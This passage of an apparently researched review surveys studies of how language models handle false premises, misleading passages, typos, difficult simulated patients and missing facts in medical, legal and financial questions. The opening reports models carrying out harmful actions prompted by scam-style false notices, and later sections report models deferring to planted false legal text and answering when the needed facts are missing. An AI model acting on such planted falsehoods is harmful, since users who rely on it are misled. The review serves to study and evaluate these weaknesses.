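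Kanaan and colleagues also fine-tuned the two smallest models on 249 false notices and 249 genuine ones, teaching them to refuse the false ones. They then tested the models on 204 real attacks from scam text messages and fact-checking archives. When Llama-3.1-8B rated the message's credibility first, its rate of harmful actions fell from 78% to 27%, with almost no loss on genuine requests. Gemma-2-9B's fell from 87% to 16%, but it also carried out fewer genuine requests, 84% instead of 98%. Without the rating, the fine-tuned Llama still acted on 71% of the attacks, and the result varied a lot between training runs. Much of its improvement apparently depended on being asked about credibility, which a real user wouldn't do.

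### Why models go along with false statements

One possible cause is that models give more weight to the text in the prompt than to what they learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* supports this, since a fluent passage about a false capital made all 31 models it tested more likely to give that capital. Models also often accepted false advice in discharge notes, which fits this explanation, although some of them may not have learned that the advice was wrong.

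Text can also affect an answer without the model accepting it as true. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Zhao and Yang (2026) put a false health claim before each question, along with a statement that evidence did not support it. Accuracy still fell by an average of 7.2 points across four small models, with drops ranging from 2.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B to 12.4 for Mistral-7B. Zhao and Yang suggest that the models gave the context too much weight compared with their own knowledge.

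Their examples look more like distraction. Three of the four models changed a correct "yes" to "maybe" on a question about lung cancer survival after reading a largely unrelated claim about intensive-care triage. The largest average drop, about 12 points, came when the models had to judge whether a tweet was for or against COVID-19 vaccines. A model could easily confuse the opinion in the false claim with the one in the tweet. The samples are also small, with 100 questions per task, and Mistral-7B is the only model whose confidence intervals with and without the claim don't overlap. Adding a true but irrelevant sentence of the same length instead would show whether the drops happened because the claim was false.

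Another possible cause is a tendency to agree with the user. Developers often train models on people's preferences between answers, and people may prefer answers that agree with them. Lim and colleagues suggest this is why commercial models, which have had more of this training, were more easily swayed by confident opinions. But those opinions came from other physicians, and the user never endorsed them, so the results show deference to reported expertise more clearly than a tendency to agree with the user. Information about the user also made almost no difference to correction suppression.

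Models' focus on the requested task better explains correction suppression. Instructions about length and scope made models accept false premises much more often than information about the user did, and the models usually corrected the same premises when those instructions were absent. In *Beyond Belief*, too, models took more harmful actions after a direct request and fewer after a question about credibility. *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025) reports a similar problem in medicine, using a dataset of common drugs that each have a brand name and a generic name. A request about these drugs can be illogical, for instance if it asks the model to recommend the generic version as a safer alternative to the brand. Models did not reliably resist such requests even when they knew enough to identify the flaw.

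Task focus can't explain the Lancet results, because there the task was to find the error. A model that accepts the cold-milk advice when asked directly to check it probably lacks the knowledge or relies too heavily on the note. Better medical knowledge or an outside source could help in that case. For the Tesla request, the model already has the right date but needs a reason to mention it.

### When a model should accept what it reads

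A model that challenged every doubtful statement would often be wrong or annoying. If a novelist wants a scene set at the launch of the Tesla Model S in an alternative 2008, the model should write it without correcting the date. It should also usually accept what users say about their own lives, because its training data doesn't cover them.

False premises are harder for a model to detect when they concern events after its training. One of Chen and colleagues' false premises compares "Gemini 4.5" with "GPT-6.5", versions that did not exist when they wrote it. When the premises were part of a task, Qwen3.5-9B accepted 68% of those about fictional versions, its highest rate for any category, but only 28% of those that credited an achievement to the wrong person or cause. Training data can give a model good grounds to reject the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, but it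 can't rule out that a company has released a new version since the training ended. A premise that was false when the researchers wrote the test may also become true later.

Following another person's opinion can also be sensible. Suppose a doctor answers 80% of a set of questions correctly and a model 60%, and their errors are independent. The doctor alone will be right on 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of the questions and the model alone on 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%, so when only one of them is right, it is the doctor nearly three times out of four. The model should therefore give the doctor's opinion considerable weight, especially on hard questions where its own accuracy is low. In the tests by Lim and colleagues and by Oh and colleagues, the opinion given to the model was always wrong, so following it was always a mistake. Including correct opinions as well would show whether a model can judge when to follow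 one.

General suspicion can make a model reject true information. Gemini rejected genuine notices after a warning, and Qwen2.5-7B rejected nearly all the true statements about cancer in Wang, Shwartz and Gonen's test. A model can often avoid both accepting false claims and rejecting true ones by stating its assumptions. If a user asks about a software version the model doesn't recognise, it can say that it has no information about that version and work from the details the user provides. A mistaken calendar entry is usually easy to reverse, but a payment may not be, so a model that doubts a payment notice should check it with another source or ask the user before sending money.

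## Patients' messages: errors, gaps and tone in medical prompts

A patient's message can mislead a model even when every statement in it is true. Patients misspell drug names, forget when a symptom began, leave out what embarrasses them, and sound frightened or offhand. Spelling and tone shouldn't change the advice they get, but a missing fact sometimes should, because the model may need to ask about it first.

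### Misspelled, misheard and missing words

In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (*JMIR AI*, 2026), Joshi, Mehta and colleagues damaged text in three ways. They added typing errors and deleted words, each at levels of 10%, 30% and 50%, and replaced words with homophones ("decease" for "disease") at 10%, 20% and 30%. They call the deletions redaction, because patients sometimes withhold private details.

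The models had three tasks: labelling the sentiment of a tweet, sorting medical abstracts into three disease categories, and answering a question about a clinical note. A GPT model and a Llama model did all three, while BlueBERT, an older type of model trained on medical text, did only the first two.

Performance stayed stable or improved in 151 of 270 cases, or 56%. Each case is one performance measure in one test condition. The study has eight pairings of a model with a task, each tested with three kinds of noise at three levels, which makes 72 conditions. The 54 classification conditions have four measures each, such as accuracy, and the 18 question-answering conditions have three each, all comparing the answer with a reference text. Measures of the same output tend to rise and fall together, so 270 overstates the amount of evidence. The next table counts each condition once.

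| Noise | Improved | Stable | Worse | Fell below half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Redaction | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

The share that stayed stable or improved is still 56% (40 of 72), but the share that improved falls from 14% to 7%. "Stable" means that a score lost less than 5% of its original value. "Worse" means that it lost between 5% and half, so drops from 80 to 75 and from 80 to 45 both count as worse.

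Redaction did the most harm: it produced no improvements and all four collapses. One reason is that it can remove information permanently. In a question about a patient's "scleral icterus" (yellowing of the whites of the eyes) and "quality of life", the program deleted "icterus" and "life". Deleting "life" only garbles the text, because any reader can restore it, but "icterus" is much harder to guess. The comparison with homophones is less certain, because homophones never affected more than 30% of words.

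The study only partly shows whether noise in health terms does more harm than noise in other words. At the 10% level, answers about clinical notes tended to be worse when more of the damaged words were health terms. At higher levels, Joshi and colleagues saw no clear difference, perhaps because so much else was damaged too. They also compared different texts, so damaging equal numbers of health terms and ordinary words in the same text would be a fairer test.

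Corrupting a health term could even raise a model's score. One abstract was about cancer of the gallbladder, which the answer key classed as a digestive disease. A model chose "neoplasm" (a tumour), which was also reasonable. When noise garbled the words "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model switched to the expected answer. This doesn't show better medical judgement, because the noise had hidden the evidence for the model's first answer.

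None of these tasks involves advising a patient on what to do, so a model that reliably labels misspelled abstracts could still give unreliable advice when a patient's message is misspelled.

### Changes in tone and typing that change the advice

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested that kind of advice. They took about 200 cases from posts on a Reddit forum where doctors answer health questions and from messages paired with summaries of fictional cancer patients. They left out cases in which the patient's sex mattered medically. They made nine altered versions of each message. A program added typing errors by inserting or replacing a letter at 3% of positions, which affects roughly one word in six. A language model changed the tone, for instance by adding "Oh god" to a message about a rash.

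GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered each version three times. Another model read the answers and recorded whether the patient should manage at home, should come in, and should get a test, referral or similar resource. The table covers the decision about managing at home. Its figures show how often that advice changed when the message was altered, minus how often it changed between repeated runs of the original message, in percentage points. The subtraction allows for chance.

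| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to self-care | Wrongly changed to self-care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
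| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

(The last column uses only the cases for which doctors' answers were available.)

Colourful language harmed the models' performance the most. It also made them less likely to recommend a visit, and they wrongly left out that recommendation in an extra 3.6% of cases.

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the main result as a 7 to 9% increase in suggestions to self-manage. In the paper, that figure is the increase in changed advice, in either direction. The increase in switches to self-care advice was smaller, and for typing errors it could be due to chance. If both increases are measured as shares of all cases, most of the extra changes that typing errors caused were towards more care.

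Overall accuracy didn't change, even though wrong changes to self-care became more common. Like the IER, the rate of wrong changes doesn't count answers that noise corrects. Those corrections may have meant that other patients were rightly told to come in, or that some unnecessary visits were prevented.

#### Differences between women and men

Under most of the changes to the messages, women's advice on whether to come in changed more often than men's, and the models more often wrongly dropped a recommended visit for women. Self-care advice changed more often for men, but women were still more likely to be wrongly told to manage at home. When messages contained extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women.

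The women and men in this comparison are different patients with different complaints, so some of the gap may come from their cases.

Gourabathina and colleagues also removed all signs of gender, asked each model to guess it, and found similar gaps between the patients it took for women and for men. They conclude that a model's perception of gender influences its advice. But the models guessed little better than chance, so something else in the messages, perhaps how urgent they sounded, must have guided them. GPT-4 recommended urgent action for none of the cancer patients it took for women. If it tends to guess "male" when a case sounds serious, the two groups already differ medically before it gives any advice.

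The study also links its changes to other groups. For example, it associates extra spaces and typing errors with people who have limited English, and uncertain language with people who have health anxiety. No one from these groups wrote the altered messages, so the results don't measure how such patients would fare.

### Would a doctor's advice change too?

A change in a model's advice is less worrying if doctors would react in the same way. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, tested 36 medical students and four models on similar changes of gender and tone, and report that the students' decisions were more stable. They measured stability by mutual information, which captures how well the answer before a change predicts the answer after it. This is a poor measure here because a model that never recommends self-care scores zero even though its advice never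 changes, and these models almost never recommended self-care.

The students recommended self-care over 30% more often when they read GPT-4's summary of a simulated consultation instead of the original case description. Giving clinic staff such summaries could therefore change their decisions, even if the model never advises a patient.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison, with ten physicians averaging 12 years' experience. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians on the original text. In the next table, clean accuracy covers all the original cases, but the change under noise covers only those where the physicians' majority view stayed the same after rewriting, so the rewriting is unlikely to have altered the medical facts.

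| | Clean accuracy (%) | Change under noise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9 | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2 | −1.3 |

The physicians' answers were stable partly because the selection removed the cases on which they had changed their minds, but that doesn't explain the models' losses. Qwen2.5-32B matched the physicians on clean text but lost 13 points on the rewritten messages, even though the rewriting was mild. One colourful version reads "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze?" MedGemma, a medical model from Google, was stable but not very useful. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 84 to 86%.

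In this study most of the models recommended more unnecessary care than the physicians did, and noise often made this worse. The 2025 study emphasised the opposite error, missed care. The two studies used different models and prompts. In the 2025 study the models wrote free answers and another model extracted the decisions, while in the 2026 study the models answered yes or no directly. Correcting for noise by making a model generally more or less cautious would therefore be unwise.

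### VeriSim: a whole conversation with a difficult patient

*VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ask for information that a patient has left out. Llama-3.1-70B plays the patient, and the model under test plays a doctor who asks one question at a time and then names a diagnosis. The 300 cases come from a synthetic collection and from real emergency department records.

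The simulated patient can be difficult in six ways, each on a scale from 0 (an ideal patient) to 4 (extreme). In the main test, every noisy patient had two of these difficulties, at levels from 1 to 3.

| Difficulty | Level 1 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Slightly unsure of exact timing | Mixes up the order of events |
| Health literacy | Uses some medical terms | Uses very basic words and points vaguely |
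| Emotion | Slightly worried | Expects the worst and exaggerates symptoms |
| Communication style | Sometimes strays from the topic | Keeps changing the subject |
| Openness | Hesitates over very sensitive topics | At first denies things such as drinking |
| Beliefs | Mentions something read online | Insists on a self-diagnosis |

These are different kinds of noise. Basic wording garbles a fact, but the doctor can recover it. Stories about the family add irrelevant text, and denying a drinking habit changes the facts the patient reports. A self-diagnosis can act as a false premise, much like the false medical claims in the previous section.

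#### Checking that the facts survive

A model told to act confused may invent symptoms, and then a wrong diagnosis would be the simulator's fault. VeriSim therefore checks each reply before the doctor sees it. A language model splits the reply into separate medical claims, and the software looks up the closest entries for each in an index built from a large medical vocabulary. The model then compares the claims with the patient's record. If the patient takes metoprolol, "my blood pressure pill" passes, but "my diabetes pill" fails if the record mentions neither diabetes nor a drug for it. When a reply fails, the simulator has up to two attempts to correct it. If neither works, the patient says something like "I'm not sure".

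On 200 claims labelled by two clinical experts, the check caught 71 of 79 invented claims and wrongly rejected 5 of 121 genuine ones. It cut the overall rate of invented facts from 24.2% to 6.7%. If 6.7% of conversations contained invented facts and all of those conversations ended in a wrong diagnosis, the inventions would still explain less than 7 percentage points of the loss in accuracy, which was at least 15 points for every model.

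| Doctor model | Ideal patient: accuracy (%) | Noisy patient: accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Longer conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.5 | 69.2 | 15.3 | 34.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.1 | 65.5 | 16.6 | 35.3 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B (medical) | 79.2 | 63.1 | 16.1 | 36.0 |
| Meditron-70B (medical) | 78.4 | 62.8 | 15.6 | 35.2 |
| BioMistral-7B (medical) | 64.2 | 41.8 | 22.4 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.8 | 40.2 | 21.6 | 48.8 |
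| Mistral-7B | 58.0 | 33.5 | 24.5 | 55.1 |

The small models lost more than a third of their accuracy and the large ones about a fifth. Medical training made little difference to the drop. Qwen2.5-72B dropped 9.7 points with one difficulty, 15.3 with two and 18.0 with three, so each extra difficulty had a smaller effect than the one before.

In 43.6% of failures, the patient's digressions or alarm misled the doctor model. In another 38.2%, the model failed to clarify a vague expression such as "sugar problems", and in the rest it settled on a diagnosis too early.

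Some of these failures would seem less serious to a doctor than to someone who saw only the scores. One simulated patient was having a panic attack but was convinced it was a heart attack, and reported chest pain, a racing heart and a family history of heart disease. The model mentioned possible anxiety but ordered heart tests first, which was scored as a wrong diagnosis. Another patient, with a new HIV infection, was too embarrassed to describe his genital sores. The model suspected glandular fever, which has similar symptoms, and asked for comprehensive blood tests. Mansouri and colleagues did not have human doctors interview the same simulated patients, so nobody knows how many of these diagnoses a doctor would have got right.

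### Why exam answers hold up better than advice

*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the contrast by presenting the cases from 1,387 medical exam questions in different formats. Models' scores fell by 10 to 26 points when the answer options were removed. They fell by another 13 to 39 points when a simulated consultation replaced the complete record, with GPT-4o dropping from 67.5% to 31.6%. An exam question supplies the relevant facts, and its options help a model make sense of garbled words. In a consultation the model has to find out the facts itself, and if it doesn't follow up a vague reply, the missing information affects everything that follows.

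Resident physicians also found the conversations hard, correctly diagnosing 48% of 60 difficult cases, while five models averaged 27%. Accuracy also varied with how patients expressed themselves, differing by 7 to 8 points between the least and most educated simulated patients, although their medical facts were identical.

A patient's emotional tone, however, had only a modest effect on diagnosis in *MedRoundsQA*, while it changed care advice considerably in the studies of patients' messages. Those studies used different models and cases, but the difference makes sense because alarm in a message is little help in identifying a disease, yet can easily sway a decision about whether the patient needs a visit, especially when that decision is close.

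Noisy input can change a model's answer even when the options are fixed, as it did with the yes-or-no decisions in *Sense and Sensitivity*. Added text made the four models in AntIF lose about a third of their correct answers to medical exam questions. The contrast holds best when a question is lightly garbled but still contains everything needed to answer it.

Whether conversation worsens the effect of noise itself is also less certain. In a separate test by Gourabathina and colleagues with about 1,300 exam and skin disease cases, diagnostic accuracy fell by an average of 7.5 points when the model read the full case description and 7.6 points in a conversation of several turns, yet they conclude that conversation makes the effect worse. Accuracy fell by between 5 and 9 points with changes as different as capital letters and a swapped gender. As with GPT-5 in Brittlebench, such similar losses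 suggest that something besides the edits may have differed between the clean and noisy runs.

### The outcome that matters to patients

Patients most need to get the right care in time, but a model's overall accuracy can hide how often it fails at this. Suppose 1,000 people write to a service and 100 of them need to see a doctor. One model correctly sends all 100 to a doctor but also sends 50 people who don't need one. Another tells 50 of the 100 to stay at home and makes no other mistakes. Both are 95% accurate, but the second leaves half the people who need a doctor without one. A useful test therefore measures missed care and unnecessary care separately, for both clean and noisy messages.

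Models often recommend too little or too much care even without added noise. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

None of the noise studies measured what patients did with the advice or whether their health suffered, and all of them used artificial noise, even when the original messages were real. Patients might ignore bad advice, ask a relative or write again, and they might also misunderstand good advice. Mohamed and colleagues cite a randomised trial with 1,298 participants in which the models alone identified the condition in 94.9% of the scenarios, but people who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The trial used set scenarios, so it doesn't show what people would do about their own symptoms. To find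 that out, researchers would have to follow real patients from their first message until a doctor made a diagnosis.

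## Legal and financial questions as laypeople write them

Legal exam questions, like medical ones, supply the facts needed for an answer. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that this makes legal benchmarks a poor guide to how well models serve people without a lawyer. Before a benchmark question reaches a model, an expert has chosen the relevant facts and put them in order, which Lou and Shin call lawyering. They use "legal reasoning" to mean applying the law to a question already prepared in this way. Existing benchmarks measure only legal reasoning, so their scores show how a model performs at its best.

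About three quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed each year in US state courts involve at least one person without a lawyer. In a survey that Lou and Shin cite, chief judges and court clerks said such people's filings were hard to read and either left out important facts or buried them in a long story. Some filings also rest on false premises taken from popular misconceptions about the law.

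### What laypeople leave out

*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment on how much people omit when they describe a legal problem. Eight law students and eight other undergraduates read about a real civil case for two minutes, then wrote from memory to a legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff. The two groups' messages were about equally long, but the law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered essential to the dispute, and the others 68.1%. With 16 writers, the gap is a rough estimate. It may also partly reflect memory, since law students probably find a case easier to remember. Memory would probably matter less for real plaintiffs, who have lived through the events.

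Models seldom pointed out such gaps. In another small test, when essential facts were missing, the three models told the user so in 4 to 7% of responses and predicted the verdict anyway in 34 to 41%.

The main test used 432 Chinese civil judgments. For each one, Zhang and colleagues prepared a complete consultation and one without the facts that decided the dispute. The models predicted whether the court had supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. The scores below measure agreement with the court, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Confusing "supported" with "dismissed" lowers the score more than confusing either with "partly supported". The middle column shows scores when the model could first question a simulated client for up to three rounds.

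| Model | Facts missing | Facts missing, model may ask | Complete facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.382 | 0.436 | 0.553 |
| LegalOne-8B (legal) | 0.337 | 0.366 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.348 | 0.386 | 0.469 |

Asking questions recovered about 40% of Claude's loss and a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The simulated client was cooperative, so real clients might help less. In a separate test, Claude scored 0.386 when its questions failed to bring out the missing facts, which was worse than if it had asked nothing, apparently because the useless exchange acted as added noise.

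Lou and Shin predict that better models could widen the gap between people with and without lawyers, because only a well-prepared question lets a model use its full ability. The LexPilot scores partly support this. The difference between the first and last columns is about 0.2 for the three closed models, which are the strongest, and between 0.06 and 0.17 for the other seven. But models that did better with complete facts mostly did better with missing facts too, so people without lawyers also benefit. The models all date from about the same time, so comparing them can't show whether the gap has been growing.

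### Typing errors in law exam questions

Lou and Shin also ran a small trial with 100 randomly chosen four-option multiple-choice questions from *LEXam*, a benchmark based on 340 law exams. A program added a typing error every two, three or four words by dropping a letter, swapping two letters or replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. They tested GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini, all small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025.

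Accuracy generally fell for all three, and their ranking changed. Lou and Shin show the size of the drops only in a graph, and for some models more errors didn't always mean lower accuracy. They also put 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before and after each question, or scattered such sentences through it. This also tended to lower accuracy, although the same change sometimes raised one model's accuracy and lowered another's.

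A sample of 100 questions can reveal a large effect but not a small one. The 95% margin of error on a score near 50% is about 10 points either way. As with AntIF's prompts, a drop is easier to judge from the number of answers that changed in each direction. Suppose accuracy falls by 5 points. If five answers became wrong and none became right, chance would produce that result only 3% of the time. If 15 became wrong and 10 became right, chance would produce at least that many losses 21% of the time. The changes in ranking are even weaker evidence, because models with similar scores could easily swap ranks on another 100 questions.

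The noise was also much heavier than in ordinary messages. In Lou and Shin's printed example of one error every four words, nearly half of the words contain an error. Some loss of accuracy on legal questions is plausible, since both large and small models lost accuracy in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, but GPT-5.2 lost only about 2 points on general academic questions at a 40% error rate. The LEXam trial doesn't show how a current model would handle a tenant's message with two or three misspellings. Lou and Shin present the trial as a starting point for larger tests and draw no firm conclusions from it.

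### When a small error changes the case

The printed example also contains a more worrying kind of error, one that introduces a negation. In the original, an expert values a property "on demand of Katrina". The program swapped two pairs of letters, changing this to "no demand fo Katrina". Most readers would guess the intended wording, but in another sentence such an error might go unnoticed.

Suppose a contract lets customers return goods for a refund within 14 days of delivery. A customer who received a laptop on 3 May and sent it back on 16 May is entitled to a refund. If she asks whether she is owed one but types 26 May by mistake, the right answer becomes no. If she also writes that the seller "did agree" to a late return when he did not, the answer could change back to yes. Confusing "lessor" (the owner who lets a property) with "lessee" (the tenant) could also reverse the answer to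 a question about who must pay for repairs.

The date 26 May looks plausible, as most wrong numbers do. Legal rules tend to have sharp limits, so a one-day error can decide a case. A model also needs to know when and where the events happened, because the law differs between places and changes over time.

A test that adds random errors to legal questions therefore needs either a lawyer to recheck the answers or a program that leaves dates, amounts, parties and negations unchanged. Protecting those details keeps the answer key valid, but the test then doesn't measure how models handle errors in the facts that matter most. AntIF's low error rates in law have the same limit, because it added text without changing the contracts.

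### Passages that misstate the law

A user can also describe the case correctly but rely on a repealed or misquoted rule. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when an authoritative-looking passage supports a wrong answer. A language model wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of European Union legal acts in which one act repeals, corrects, extends or otherwise affects the other. The tested models answered with no passages, with the genuine text of both acts, and with rewritten text.

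One question concerns which rules governed catches of two fish, saithe and herring, on 30 December 1983. A new regulation covered saithe, but an older one still covered herring. The rewritten text added the word "UNIFORM" to the new regulation's title and a statement that it replaced all temporary arrangements, and moved the provisions on herring to a less obvious place. The new regulation then seemed to cover both fish, and the old rule for herring to have lapsed. In another item, the rewrite raised a threshold from 2,800 to 2,900 million ECU (a forerunner of the euro), so a duty to inform the Council no longer appeared to apply. None of the rewrites stated the wrong answer outright.

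For comparison, Molfetta and colleagues used MedQA's exam questions with background passages written by a language model. The medical rewrites changed details such as symptoms, test results, patient characteristics or disease mechanisms. They replaced more words than the legal rewrites but moved less of the text around.

| Model | Law: no passage (%) | Law: genuine (%) | Law: rewritten (%) | Medicine: no passage (%) | Medicine: genuine (%) | Medicine: rewritten (%) |
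|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 18.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 13.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 80.7 | 82.9 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 89.7 | 18.8 |

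With rewritten legal text, every model except Llama scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so the text must have led them to wrong options. Even with only about a fifth of the legal text changed, GPT-OSS-20B scored just 35.7%.

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models are more easily misled in law than in medicine, but this depends on the baseline. When rewritten passages replaced genuine ones, scores fell more in law for every model but Llama. However, genuine passages had raised the legal scores by 21 to 36 points and the medical ones by no more than 3, so the legal scores had further to fall. Compared with having no passage, rewritten passages lowered scores more in medicine for five of the seven models, all except the two GPT-OSS models.

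The table also gives limited support to the paper's conclusion that larger models defer more to false authority. Llama resisted the legal rewrites best, but it had also made the least use of the genuine text, so it may simply have followed the documents less closely. The two GPT-OSS models scored almost the same, although one is six times the size of the other.

A bigger problem is deciding which answer is right. The legal questions are about what the regulations provide, and the model receives altered versions of them. Unless it has memorised the original text, such as a fishing rule from 1983, it has little basis for rejecting the new wording, and the answer marked wrong may be the best reading of the text it was given. In MedQA, by contrast, the question keeps the patient's description intact, so a model can check the passage against it.

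The instructions also differed. The medical prompt warned that the passages might be "partially incorrect", while the legal prompt gave a milder warning and told the model to pay close attention to how one act affected the other. The low legal scores therefore show that models can't authenticate a legal text by reading it, but they are weaker evidence that models defer to authority against their own knowledge. A better test would give the model both the altered text and the official version. That would also be closer to what a legal service should do, which is to look up the current law instead of relying on what a user has pasted.

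### Financial questions and missing documents

*Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025) tests expert and non-expert wording more directly, in finance. It introduced FailSafeQA, a set of 220 questions about the annual reports of US companies. Each question has three noisy versions.

| Version | How the researchers made it |
|---|---|
| Misspelled | A program split or merged words, substituted similar-looking words or inserted common misspellings |
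| Incomplete | Llama-3.1-405B shortened the question into something like a search query, and people chose the best results |
| Non-expert | The same model replaced financial terms with everyday language |

In one non-expert version, "What is the primary reason for the revenue increase in 2017?" becomes "Why did the company make more money in 2017?" Many people would take "make more money" to mean profit, which can fall while revenue rises. Some answers to the non-expert versions may therefore be reasonable answers to a different question.

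Kamble and colleagues also added scanning errors to the reports and, in separate tests, left the report out or replaced it with an unrelated one. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, rated every response from 1 to 6, and a rating of 4 or more counted as acceptable. The robustness score (*R*) is the share of questions that a model answers acceptably in all five versions: the original, the three noisy questions and the scanned report. The grounding score (*G*) is the share of acceptable responses when the report is missing or unrelated, where the model should decline and explain why. A compliance score combines them, giving more weight to grounding:

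compliance = 1.25 × *R* × *G* / (0.25 × *G* + *R*)

For OpenAI's o3-mini, with *R* = 0.90 and *G* = 0.59, this gives 0.63. The next table shows results for six of the 24 models, all from 2024 or early 2025 and now mainly of historical interest. Its first four columns of figures give the share of acceptable answers.

| Model | Original | Misspelled | Incomplete | Non-expert | Robustness | Grounding | Compliance |
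|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Palmyra-Fin | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

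Misspellings did little harm, and non-expert wording did somewhat more. The models had far more trouble declining to answer. The most robust model, o3-mini, failed to decline properly in 41% of cases. Its grounding score fell from 0.63 for ordinary questions to 0.27 when the user wanted a piece of writing such as a blog post.

Palmyra-Fin had the highest compliance score of the 24 models, but it led Qwen2.5-32B by only 0.01. Palmyra-Fin comes from Writer, the company where Kamble and colleagues work. The judge was a Qwen model, which may have biased the scores towards Qwen models.

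*FinTrust* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight newer models on FailSafeQA's questions, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, and found the same weakness. Average ratings out of 6 were between 5.6 and 5.9 on questions the models could answer from the report, but between 3.1 and 4.5 on those they couldn't. DeepSeek-V3 did best on the unanswerable questions and DeepSeek-R1 worst. These averages aren't comparable with the earlier scores, because the judge differed and an average of 4 can hide many unacceptable responses.

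A financial question can also lack a premise needed to answer it, even when the relevant document is provided. In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed conditions such as the accounting standard or the valuation method from exam questions, so that no single answer was justified. They report consistent drops in performance, but their figures are mixed. On the English questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 79.2%, while GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 78.4% to 89.1%.

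The two sets may differ in more than the missing condition. In the example Dai and colleagues print, the original question is which statement about a bond's return is correct, while the revised question is how far its yield will fall. A clearer test would remove one condition, leave the rest of the question unchanged, and give credit only for responses that request the condition or explain how the answer depends on it.

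## Cleaning the input and changing the prompt

Developers can try to make a model more robust without retraining it or accessing its weights, either by correcting the user's text before the model answers or by changing the instructions in the prompt. In AntIF, new instructions barely helped against irrelevant numbers. Correcting the text first has worked better, but it can damage questions that had no errors.

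### A correction step that harmed clean questions

Wang and colleagues, whose 2024 study found noise in more than 40% of ShareGPT inputs, also tested an early form of correction. They added five kinds of noise to 1,000 MMLU questions: speech-recognition errors, scanning errors, grammar mistakes, typing errors and unrelated conversation. To imitate speech-recognition errors, they ran more than 1,000 hours of recordings through a small transcription model, then trained a language model to reproduce its mistakes in written text. The unrelated conversation, a single exchange from ShareGPT, lowered ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy by 3.8 points when it appeared as an earlier turn of the chat and by 7.5 points when it was joined directly to the question.

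For the four kinds of garbling noise, the researchers tried a "re-pass", in which one model corrected the question and Mistral-7B then answered the corrected version. The table shows how much this changed Mistral-7B's accuracy, in points. The last column is an average over four levels of each kind of noise.

| Model that corrected the text | Clean questions | Garbled questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | +0.4 | +2.8 |
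| Mistral-7B | −3.8 | +1.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | −5.3 | −1.9 |

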